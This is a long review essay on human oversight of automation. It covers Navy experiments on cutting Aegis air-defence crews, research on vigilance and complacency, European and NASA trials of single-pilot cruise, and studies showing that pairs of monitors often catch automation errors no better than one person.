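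Part of this change occurs because the same amount of extra work is a larger percentage of a lower starting point. The hard hour added 27 points to the observers' scores on the existing consoles and 28 on the prototype. But it added 11 points to the self-ratings on the existing consoles and 20 on the prototype, and the increase in the leaders' estimates was more than twice as large on the prototype. Two of the three measures therefore fit the earlier warning from Martin and colleagues that automation may save work mainly in quiet periods.

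Even so, crew members and observers rated the hard hour as less demanding for the small teams than for the full-size teams, and the leaders rated it only 4% more demanding. This is a strong result for teams with about half the people. But the reduction in workload was smallest in the hard hour, which matters most for crew size, and only two of the three measures showed one.

The observers' figures, which show the largest saving, are probably the least reliable of the three. Osga notes that the observers knew which system they were watching, and that the two sets of tests were about a year apart. Freeman and colleagues add that each observer watched only one person, so it is hard to tell whether two observers would have given the same score. People rating themselves knew their own effort, but the two groups were different people and may have used the scales differently.

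### What the comparison leaves open

The initiative changed the crew, the consoles and the setting at once. The teams of eight all used the old consoles, while the teams of four all used the prototype. The results therefore show that a small team with the prototype can match or beat a full team without it, but they do not show how removing four people affected performance. A team of eight on the prototype might have done better still. A navy that has already decided to buy better consoles needs to compare teams of eight and four on them before it also cuts the crew.

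The prototype was also tested on the one large scenario that had guided its design, according to Santoro and Kieras (2005) in *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*. Operators could not change which events prompted the software to create a task. Those events followed a response plan that experts had agreed for that scenario. In a real battle, the enemy may do something nobody wrote a rule for, and the software may then fail to prompt the crew. The test shows little about how four people would manage in that case.

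There is especially little evidence about the enhanced version, which only two teams used. Santoro and Kieras report that experienced teams tended to fall back on their familiar chain of command and ways of communicating, which made the effect of the new task list hard to measure. Osga calculates that the Aegis teams varied so much that standard statistical tests would have required more than 20 teams.

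The scenario also contained only about an hour and a half of activity, with a break in the middle, while a typical watch lasts six hours. Crews knew that something would happen.

### Who checked the identifications

The designers most wanted to automate identification, because it was slow and complicated and took several people's time. It is also the step the Vincennes crew got wrong. If software labels an airliner as hostile, someone has to notice the mistake before the ship fires.

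On the prototype, operators still had to select each aircraft and verify its label. Santoro and Kieras describe this as an assumed part of the job, to be done at some suitable time. Brockett and colleagues also say that crew members had to verify the identifications mentally, but they call this process "negligible" with the new watchstation. When they checked their simulation of the new system against the real teams, they therefore left out the time until a crew member first identified an aircraft and the number of aircraft identified.

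Leaving these two measures out was reasonable for a study of speed, since the software now made the identifications. Neither would have shown how well people checked the software's labels, because both count identifications whether right or wrong. A better test would have included some deliberately wrong labels and recorded how many the crew corrected and how long they took. Neither Osga nor Brockett and colleagues describe such a trial. The software may have mislabelled some aircraft, since the scenario included enemies posing as airliners, but they do not report how many labels were wrong or how many the operators changed.

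The small teams probably had enough time to check each aircraft. If each of the 79 aircraft needed a 20-second check, the work would take about 26 minutes, or 7% of the time available to four people over 90 minutes. Checking each aircraft three times, as new evidence arrived, would take 22%. This estimate is rough, and the aircraft did not arrive evenly, but it suggests that the cut in headcount did not by itself make verification impossible. It does not show whether the teams used the available time to check.

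Osga thought users might compare each of the software's labels with the evidence at first, but would check less often as they came to trust the software, if its labels were repeatedly right. He wanted the display to suit both habits, with a summary for quick approval and detailed evidence for users who had time, doubts or a decision with serious consequences. One window showed how well the evidence supported the current identity and how it had changed, an idea that also appeared in the TADMUS display. These details could give an operator grounds for a veto, but only if the operator opened them, and the display made it easy to approve a label without doing so.

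The researchers also tried to measure situation awareness directly. According to Freeman and colleagues, they questioned team members over the radio during the scenario, gave them questionnaires afterwards and drew inferences from the teams' actions. Campbell and Pharmer (2002), in *Assessing Team Situation Awareness in the Field*, reported several difficulties with the direct questions, but found that the teams' pattern of actions towards more and less important contacts clearly favoured the new watchstation.

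Actions are weaker evidence of understanding when software prompts them. A crew that sends a drafted warning because it appeared on the screen looks the same in the records as one that has worked out why the aircraft is dangerous. The track 132 result is open to this doubt. However, the six teams on the basic version had fewer prompts and had to gather more of the information by scanning the displays themselves, and all six noticed the aircraft's behaviour. The software helped them somewhat by colouring the symbols in that version too, but it seems unlikely that all of them were only following instructions.

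### Simulating a crew before it exists

The initiative also tested whether engineers could predict a smaller crew's workload without building its consoles. Brockett and colleagues used a task-network model, which breaks a job into small tasks and simulates operators carrying them out.

Experts first divided air defence into about 150 tasks. For each task, they estimated how long it takes, how much that time varies, and how much visual, auditory, speech, mental and manual effort it requires. The simulation then ran the scenario, in which 1,160 events triggered tasks. It assigned each task to an operator whose role covered it and who had spare capacity, choosing partly at random if several qualified. If nobody was free, the task waited. An operator's workload was the sum of the effort scores for their current tasks.

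For example, reading an aircraft's data might score 4 for visual effort and 3 for mental effort, while listening to the radio might score 3 for auditory effort and 2 for mental effort. An operator doing both would have a workload of 12, which would fall to 7 when the radio went quiet. To model a smaller crew, engineers remove operators, delete the tasks that software will do, shorten other tasks and rerun the scenario. Unlike utilisation, this method gives two hard tasks a higher score than one easy task.

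The model predicted the effects of the prototype fairly well. It predicted a 40% improvement in the time to report a new aircraft, compared with a measured 30%, and a 15% fall in average workload, which is within the range of the three human measures. It also predicted that workload would rise more steeply between the easy and hard hours with the prototype, by 40% instead of 16%. An engineer could therefore have learned in advance, from the model alone, that the prototype saved less work when the crew was busy.

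The model was less accurate at predicting what crews chose to do. On the existing consoles, the simulated team queried 44% more aircraft than real teams and warned 30% more. With the prototype, it queried 16% more and warned 17% more. Brockett and colleagues had aimed to come within 10%. They attributed the gap to two deliberate simplifications. The model represented an expert team that made no errors from fatigue or inexperience, and it included very little tactical judgement about whether to query an aircraft.

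Scott-Nash and colleagues had seen that judgement in an early comparison of the simulated team with the Aegis crews. In the hard hour, the best crew's median time to identify a highly critical aircraft was 94% shorter than its time for less critical ones. The difference was 64% for all the teams together and only 7% for the simulated team. The best crew was deciding what it could safely leave until later. Real teams also varied far more than the simulated one. This is a serious omission in the simulation for anyone setting a minimum crew, because a ship may go to sea with a below-average team.

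The model also omits the possibility that operators will accept a wrong label because the software is usually right, and this omission matters more for the veto. Whenever a simulated operator identified an aircraft, the result was correct by the rules, given the evidence available. Such a model can be used to estimate whether a crew has time to check a recommendation, but not whether they will check it or catch an error.

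### How small the team could get

Freeman and colleagues used a different program to search for the best way to share tasks among teams of various sizes. They started with a model of the eight-person Aegis team and found that a smaller team with better-assigned tasks worked faster if it had at least five people. A four-person team could match the original only if each member was also more expert or had better technical support. This supports Martin and colleagues' belief that part of the old crew's work came from poor organisation, and suggests that the Navy could have cut some posts without automating identification.

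The same program indicated that operators could specialise with very little loss of speed, though they would be less able to take over each other's tasks. That is useful for planning training, but the program scored speed, coordination and the balance of workload, not whether operators caught each other's mistakes, so cross-checking could look like wasted effort.

A third set of simulations suggests why a few extra operators still helped. With realistic limits on what each operator could see, three-operator versions missed some required actions on threatening aircraft, even when the operators talked to each other. The modellers stopped at a four-operator version, which missed none of the actions real teams had taken. In it, two operators helped the other two find and identify threats.

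The designers had hoped to move tasks freely from busy operators to idle ones, but Osga says that voice radio significantly limited this. Each circuit needed one assigned person to listen for replies from aircraft and other ships, largely regardless of workload. He thought that digital messages could replace some of the routine reports, but someone still had to listen for replies to warnings sent to aircraft. If a computer has wrongly labelled an airliner as hostile, the airliner's reply may be the best evidence the crew gets.

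### From the laboratory to the fleet

The watchstation was a concept for testing ideas, and the researchers did not intend to install it on ships as it stood. But it influenced the Navy's requirements. Osga quotes a 2001 requirements document that lists multi-modal watchstations, with tasks shared across the watch team, as one way to reduce the number of people on watch.

The prototype was meant for the DD-21, which the Navy replaced in late 2001 with a new programme that led to the Zumwalt class. The Navy had once planned to build 32 DD-21s, but it built only three Zumwalts. It is unclear how much of the prototype was used in their consoles.

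The DD-21 plan had called for cutting the whole crew from 350 people to 95, but the experiments supported a cut of about four people in one team, on one kind of mission. Osga wrote that the work applied only to the ship's command centre and did not imply smaller crews for the ship's other functions. Even in the command centre, he wrote, decision aids make smaller crews possible but do not directly reduce them unless the Navy also changes how it operates.

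## Watching automation alone: vigilance, fatigue and single-pilot cruise

The Aegis teams had about 90 minutes of activity and knew that something would happen. An airline crew crossing an ocean can go for hours with the autopilot flying correctly and nothing needing attention. Aircraft makers have proposed having one pilot monitor this part of the flight while the other sleeps. The workload in a quiet cruise is low enough for one person, but it is less clear whether that person would notice a problem and who would catch their mistakes.

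### Why people miss rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank dial. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. Over two hours, 48 of about 7,200 movements were double steps.

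People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this early decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's experiments were the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Telling them after each signal whether they had caught it helped too. A lone pilot can use neither remedy, because taking turns requires a second person who is awake, and feedback on a missed signal requires someone else to have noticed it.

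Researchers still disagree about the cause. One group blames boredom and underload, arguing that the mind drifts because a monotonous task does not hold attention. Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997), in *'Oops!'*, asked people to press a key for every digit except 3. Participants tended to fall into a rhythm and press it for the 3 as well.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue the opposite in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. People rate the workload of these tasks as high, and their performance drops further when signals come faster or when they have to compare each one with something in memory. Blood flow in the brain also slows as detection falls. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. People who learn that signals are rare want more evidence before they report one, so they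 miss more real signals but also raise fewer false alarms.

The explanations matter for crew size because boredom calls for giving the pilot more to do, while depletion calls for rest. The evidence for depletion is strong in laboratory tasks that require a judgement every second or so. A pilot in cruise makes far fewer judgements, so boredom is probably the larger problem there.

### Monitoring a machine that behaves consistently

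In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, were supervising automation. The 24 participants, who were not pilots, steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software found and fixed engine faults. When the software missed a fault, the participant had to notice it on the gauges and correct it.

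For some participants, the software caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the variable software detected 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for people with the constant software. Consistency seems to have mattered more than reliability, since people did about equally badly at both constant levels. In a further experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults the software missed, whichever version they had.

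The result is encouraging for a pilot whose only task is to watch the automation, but worrying for one who also handles the radio, the weather and the route. Even the better software missed two faults every ten minutes. Airliner systems fail much more rarely, so the experiment does not show how someone would perform after years without a failure.

In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised a good objection to the word "complacency". A person who seldom checks a very reliable system may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss some failures. Researchers can call someone complacent only if that person checks less often than an ideal observer would. If this is right, lone pilots need an alarm or a second observer, and telling them to be more vigilant will achieve little because their habits already fit a machine that almost always works.

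### One pilot awake and one asleep

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs) and published the results in June 2025. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a long-haul flight with two pilots, one of whom would fly alone with the autopilot on for 120 to 150 minutes of the cruise while the other slept. The aim is to carry fewer pilots on long flights, which now often have a third or fourth so that crew members can take turns resting.

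Single-pilot cruise extends an existing practice. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, then take 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. The proposed single-pilot periods would be about three times as long and a planned part of the flight.

Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024), in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, reviewed the literature for the study and found no good evidence about the effects of being alone in a cockpit for a long time. Simons and Maher (2025) add that data from today's long-haul crews cannot provide this evidence, because those crews do not leave one pilot alone for hours.

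Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested the plan in an Airbus A320 simulator. They wanted ten crews but recruited only five in ten months. The pilots had slept about three and a half hours, arrived at 3 a.m. and began the simulated flight at 6 a.m. Half an hour later, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned 150 minutes. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, and the captain had to wake the first officer.

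Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. This is the source of the finding that 80% of crews were highly fatigued, which Zon and Roelen repeat. For the two captains who flew the full period, average sleepiness on a nine-point scale rose from 5 at the start to 8.5 after 90 minutes. At that point, their workload was at the lowest possible rating and their boredom was 6 out of 7. Several captains believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

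These figures do not show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the short night and the passing hours might have tired the captains anyway. The captains also went without the coffee and snacks they normally use to stay alert. On the other hand, some of them moved around less and called the cabin or air traffic control less often to avoid waking their colleague, so a sleeping pilot in the next seat may make it harder to stay awake than an empty seat would.

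Fischer and colleagues measured how sleepy the captains felt, but did not test whether the captains would notice a subtle problem. The emergency they simulated was an engine fire, which sets off a loud warning. Zon and Roelen note that the hardest failures to detect are those that trigger no alert, such as a wrong position caused by faked satellite signals, and that detecting them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. Missing such a failure because the automation did not flag it is an omission error, which research on vigilance and complacency would predict.

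### Waking the second pilot

The plan depends on the sleeping pilot being useful soon after waking. Zon and Roelen cite earlier research in which sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, lasted up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found less of a problem. Fischer and colleagues started the engine fire three minutes after the airport closure and compared the three crews whose first officer had just woken with the two whose first officer had been up for about an hour.

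| Average minutes from the fire warning | First officer awake for an hour (two crews) | First officer just awake (three crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Both groups completed the urgent steps at about the same speed. The crews with a pilot who had just woken took longer to clear the warning, but that step is not urgent, and most of the difference came from one crew that took 11 minutes. On this evidence, a crew can put out an engine fire even if one pilot was asleep a few minutes earlier.

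The test conditions were fairly mild for the sleepers, however. In the two interrupted crews with usable sleep recordings, the first officers had slept for 38 minutes on average and woke in the morning from the lightest stage of sleep. According to a review by Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon, waking from deeper sleep or after sleep loss can worsen the grogginess of sleep inertia, and any prediction about pilots' performance remains hypothetical. Fischer and colleagues also measured speed, although sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more. Their scenario required the crew to choose another airport, but they had too few crews to analyse how well the pilots made that decision.

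One of the three first officers who had just woken said he was not fit to act. His captain did both jobs and checked his own work as well as he could. He managed it, but said it took more effort. This case is arguably the trial's most important result for crew size, because only one of the two pilots aboard was available for the emergency. The average times do not show it.

Some emergencies may leave a sleeping pilot too little time to respond. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. Zon and Roelen doubt whether 15 seconds is enough for the pilot to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask. Automatic descent would reduce the danger, and they assume that suitable aircraft would have it.

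The pilot flying may also need the toilet, since the average time between visits is a little over two hours, less than the longest planned period alone. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand the controls to a colleague who may still be groggy. The pilots in the A320 trial thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

### Decisions made alone

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used an Airbus A350 simulator to study pilots' decisions. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in which the senior pilot left the cockpit and waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar while the other pilot flew. Nobody slept, and scenario events ended each solo period after about 10 to 38 minutes. The results therefore provide little evidence about fatigue or boredom, but they show what experienced pilots do when problems arise and they have nobody to discuss them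 with.

In the first scenario, a passenger became ill near Portugal. The cabin crew called four times, and the passenger seemed to recover before getting much worse. Four of the nine pilots asked their colleague to return after the first or second call. The other five waited until the fourth, when a doctor wanted the aircraft to land immediately. By then the pilot flying had to handle the emergency and brief the returning captain at the same time. Pilots said afterwards that more experienced colleagues would probably wait longer, and that nobody likes to wake a captain for no good reason.

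One pilot decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport. The error came to light only after the captain returned. Niedermeier and Buch's fuller account suggests that the pilot realised it himself while explaining his reasoning during the handover briefing. So even without knowing the answer, a colleague can help by getting someone to explain a decision aloud, which software that checks only the final choice would not do.

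This case is also weaker evidence against flying alone than it first appears. In another crew, the captain had returned early but still chose Lisbon at first, having missed a notice about the airport. That crew also changed its mind later. Two people can miss the same notice, but they have more chances than one person to correct the mistake.

Such corrections were fairly common. In six of the 18 flights, the pilot decided on a new airport before the captain returned, and the crew changed two of those decisions after the two pilots discussed them. In their summary, Niedermeier and Buch report four changes out of eight, apparently because they include decisions made while the captain was back but still not allowed to help. Not every change corrected a mistake, since the best airport depended on the weather, the runway and the time available.

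The second scenario was a technical emergency over the Atlantic. One hydraulic system overheated, and a second began to fail as soon as the captain sat down again. All nine pilots carried out the checklist correctly alone, which supports the manufacturers' case. But the median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 for the medical emergency. Two pilots gave the maximum of 10, and two others gave zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a warning sounded. Several said they could cope because the A350 displays clear explanations of its failures and the autopilot kept working, and that the task would have been much harder in an older aircraft.

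Returning captains caught up quickly. They rated their grasp of the situation higher than the pilots who had been flying rated theirs, with medians of 47 and 33 on a scale from 4 to 70. Many said the aircraft's status displays made it easy to catch up. However, they had been away for only a few minutes, and people can overestimate how well informed they are.

The experimenters also told captains to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes after being called back, to allow for grogginess. In 11 of the 18 flights the captain broke this rule. This did no harm because the captains had not been asleep, but it suggests that captains would not keep to a fixed waiting period in a real emergency, when they have just woken and may feel alert before they are. Zon and Roelen warn that people tend to misjudge how groggy they are. Following the rule can also cause problems. One pilot flew on towards Iceland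 while waiting for the captain to become available, moving further from airports in Britain.

### If the lone pilot becomes incapacitated

Pilots cross-check each other's condition as well as each other's decisions. They learn to suspect a problem if a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks in a row. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1971 experiment by Harper and colleagues in which one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took 1.5 minutes on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes.

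Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare. Roelen and colleagues' upper estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64 is about one case per million hours, or one in every 400,000 solo periods of 150 minutes. Milder impairment is far more common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025) estimates from a survey of European pilots that pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in one in 200 solo periods. The estimate depends on memory and on who chose to answer, and it probably includes ordinary tiredness. But it leaves out cases that no colleague noticed, and a pilot alone in the cockpit would have no colleague there to notice.

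Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US data from the 1980s with 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and in each case the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. There were also 32 cases on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the danger of solo cruise, because those aircraft had much less automation than a modern airliner and their pilots had no sleeping colleague to call on. It is more relevant to proposals for flying an entire airline flight with one pilot.

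Replacing the second pilot with a sensor is difficult. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with them. Movement interferes with heart monitors, which may also be uncomfortable, and pilots may not accept constant medical surveillance. Roelen and colleagues describe a trade-off that also affects other alarms, in which a sensitive system gives many false warnings but a less sensitive one may take several minutes to detect that a pilot is asleep or dead.

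Some aircraft monitor pilot activity instead. A Boeing system displays a message if the pilots have not touched certain controls for a set time. This works best when pilots have reason to touch the controls, but in a quiet cruise an alert pilot may do nothing for long periods. The system could prompt the pilot to respond at intervals, as systems in train cabs do, but this would add a routine task that the pilot might come to do without thinking.

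A member of the cabin crew could also look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average delay before the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as the other pilots took in the 1971 experiment. A visitor might miss confused thinking that another pilot would recognise. Cargo flights also have no cabin crew. Regular visits would still help keep a bored pilot awake.

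### What the European study could conclude

Zon and Roelen concluded that solo cruise cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Their main concerns were sleep inertia, the detection of incapacitation and the loss of the cross-check. They found no technology or procedure that could replace the cross-check. Software may be able to verify predictable actions, but not every decision, and pilots who check their own work can easily repeat their mistakes.

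This conclusion does not establish that solo cruise is unsafe. The manufacturers said their aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, support handovers and reduce workload, but they did not give the researchers the details. Zon and Roelen therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work, and the simulator crews did not have them. Better equipment might solve some of the problems. But the manufacturers are asking for permission to remove a safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence, and without the details, the existing rule is the safer choice.

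The 14 crews in the two simulators were enough to reveal ways solo cruise could fail, but far too few to measure how often it would. A much better test would use night flights, real sleep, the manufacturers' own systems and a comparison group of crews with both pilots awake. It should also include a few faults that set off no alarm.

### NASA's comparison of crew sizes

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration had already run a larger trial, described in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017). Eighteen two-pilot airline crews flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator in normal conditions and with system failures. The researchers compared the normal arrangement of two pilots at the controls with a reduced crew, in which one pilot was away resting, and with a single pilot.

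Workload was significantly higher for single pilots than for full crews, and pilots rated both safety and their own performance as significantly worse when flying alone. Yet single pilots and full crews both overcame the failures every time. Both sides of the debate over crew reduction can therefore cite the trial, since one pilot can usually land the aircraft safely but has less capacity left if something else goes wrong.

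The hardest failures removed the automation itself. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety for Normal and Non-Normal Airline Operations* (2016), Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report that when the simulated aircraft lost its electrical generators, the pilots had no autopilot or automatic throttle and had to fly by hand while working through checklists. The pilots considered the workload and level of safety unacceptable with fewer than two people flying. The A350 pilots also thought a working autopilot was essential. A crew therefore needs to be large enough to handle some failures without the automation.

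The 737 cockpit was designed for two pilots, and NASA added no special support for a pilot flying alone. Pilots could do better in a cockpit designed for solo cruise. The trial also focused on emergencies, so, like the A350 experiment, it shows more about busy moments than about hours of monitoring.

### The arguments of manufacturers and unions

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new equipment, procedures and training could keep solo cruise as safe as today's flights. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the companies the European researchers consulted. These companies have a commercial interest in the plan, since aircraft that need fewer pilots would appeal to airlines. Supporters also say that planned sleep would leave pilots more rested, but the A320 trial gave this only mixed support.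 One of the two first officers who had a full rest was clearly less tired afterwards than his captain, while the other was just as tired.

Unions see the plan mainly as a way to save money. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) argue that automation should support two pilots, not replace one of them, and that a lone pilot would be more tired and have no one to catch errors. They also fear that new pilots would learn less from experienced ones, a concern that pilots in the A320 trial shared. The federations' members have jobs to protect, but their lives are also at stake, and pilots know the work better than anyone else in the debate.

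The unions sometimes go beyond the evidence. They cite the European research as showing that flying alone increases fatigue, although the A320 trial had no two-pilot comparison. They also treat the risks as intolerable, while Zon and Roelen concluded only that nobody has shown them to be acceptable. Both sides can easily exaggerate because the experiments are so small. The dispute may have helped keep them small, as Fischer and colleagues suggest that political sensitivity was one reason so few pilots volunteered.

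The savings are also uncertain. Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit if the limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. The plan would save money if regulators allowed two pilots to work longer because each had slept on board, but the flight would then depend on that sleep. Several pilots in the A350 trial worried that waking a colleague early might leave the crew without enough permitted hours to reach the destination. The pilot on duty alone would still have the authority to call for help at any time, but each call could mean diverting a full aircraft, so a pilot who was only slightly uneasy might wait.

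## Whether a second person catches the machine's errors

Zon and Roelen counted the loss of the cross-check among the main risks of having one pilot fly the cruise alone. But a cross-check helps only if the second person notices what the first missed. Two people who watch the same automation on the same screen may trust it for the same reasons and overlook the same mistake. Psychologists have compared pairs with single operators since the 1990s, and in several experiments the second person added much less than a crew planner might expect.

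### Errors that come with the aid

Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation that other available information contradicts, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether people would miss the same problems without an aid.

In Skitka's study, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched for gauges moving into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and map were always right.

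People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while people without it missed 0.18. The group with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet this group gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The total score alone would justify installing the aid, but it doesn't show that the aid introduced errors people hardly ever made without it.

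These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, well below the true figure. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, so doubt helped somewhat, but general doubt is of little use to someone who doesn't check the gauge when a particular instruction appears. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots make similar errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on either the wing or the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the software. Performance fell further with the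 aid that recommended a response.

This suggests that software should leave more of the decision to the person, but the evidence is mixed. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. Some had an aid that only diagnosed faults, while others had one that also managed the fault once they approved its plan. Automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues found that people spent more time checking diagnoses when the software would act unless they vetoed it. This would favor override mode, but the two groups worked under different time pressure, so the result is hard to interpret.

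### Pairs compared with single operators

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. She recruited 144 students, who worked either alone (48 students) or in pairs (48 pairs), and gave them four flights with the same task and kind of aid as before. They again had six chances to make each type of error. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

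Participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors on average, and having a second person made no significant difference to either. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and single operators, so the size of any difference is unknown. If two people missed events independently of each other, pairs should have made about 1.5 fewer omission errors than single operators. Judging by the spread of the scores, that is about four times the likely sampling error, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit of that size, but a benefit of half an error could easily have gone unnoticed.

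The same experiment tested some cheaper remedies. Participants who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. The training had no effect on omission errors, and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) also reports this result. This is probably because an instruction on the screen gives people something to check, while an aid that has missed an event gives them no reason to look.

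NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots, who also made these errors when working in pairs. The study had no comparable group of pilots working alone, so it shows that trained crews can show automation bias but not whether they make fewer errors than a lone pilot would.

### Why two people miss the same thing

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggested that people accept a wrong recommendation in three ways. Some do not check all the relevant information, some see that it contradicts the software and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. The researchers also cite two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without fully checking it.

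A second person should help most with lapses of attention, since two people are unlikely to lapse at the same moment. The benefit is smaller if both skip the check because the software has been right all day. It may disappear if both see evidence that contradicts the software but assume the software is right.

This shared trust can come from training together. In the earlier studies, people relied on the aid more if they had never seen it fail during training, so two operators who trained on a simulator whose software always worked would both be prone to relying on it too much. Trust can also spread through an organisation, as it did among Patriot crews.

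A second person may also miss an error when both people rely on the same information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Another reviewer on each case would have helped little if that person had also treated the accounts as proof.

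### Less effort when someone else is responsible

People sometimes work less hard on a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. One explanation is that people make less effort when they expect it not to matter, and a second person's effort may not matter because one diligent person can often do all the checking. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

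Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, counted how often people checked a machine's diagnoses. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes while software made 144 diagnoses. To check one, a participant had to start within five seconds and open two readings. Participants also had to do mental arithmetic and change coolant. Half worked alone. The others learned that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's combined result would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens.

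On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Pairs had a clear advantage for about eight minutes, but then it mostly disappeared. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more diagnoses and people with partners checked slightly fewer.

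Two people who each worked at the solo rate and skipped diagnoses independently would have covered 137. At the lower rate of people with partners, they would have covered 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did. The loss therefore came from lower effort, since partners were not especially likely to skip the same diagnoses. The pairs may still have had a real advantage, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. They left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for people working alone, but required twice as many people.

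The software in this experiment never failed, so it measured what people checked, not what they would have caught. Other experiments included failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel found that people who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Domeinski and colleagues had found the same drop in checking in 2007. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task each found 25% fewer failures on average than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than single operators.

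In both the 2013 and 2018 experiments, telling participants that they would receive feedback on their individual performance reduced loafing. In the 2018 experiments, pairs told this also did better than single operators. A military unit could do something similar by recording each person's checks and discussing them after an exercise.

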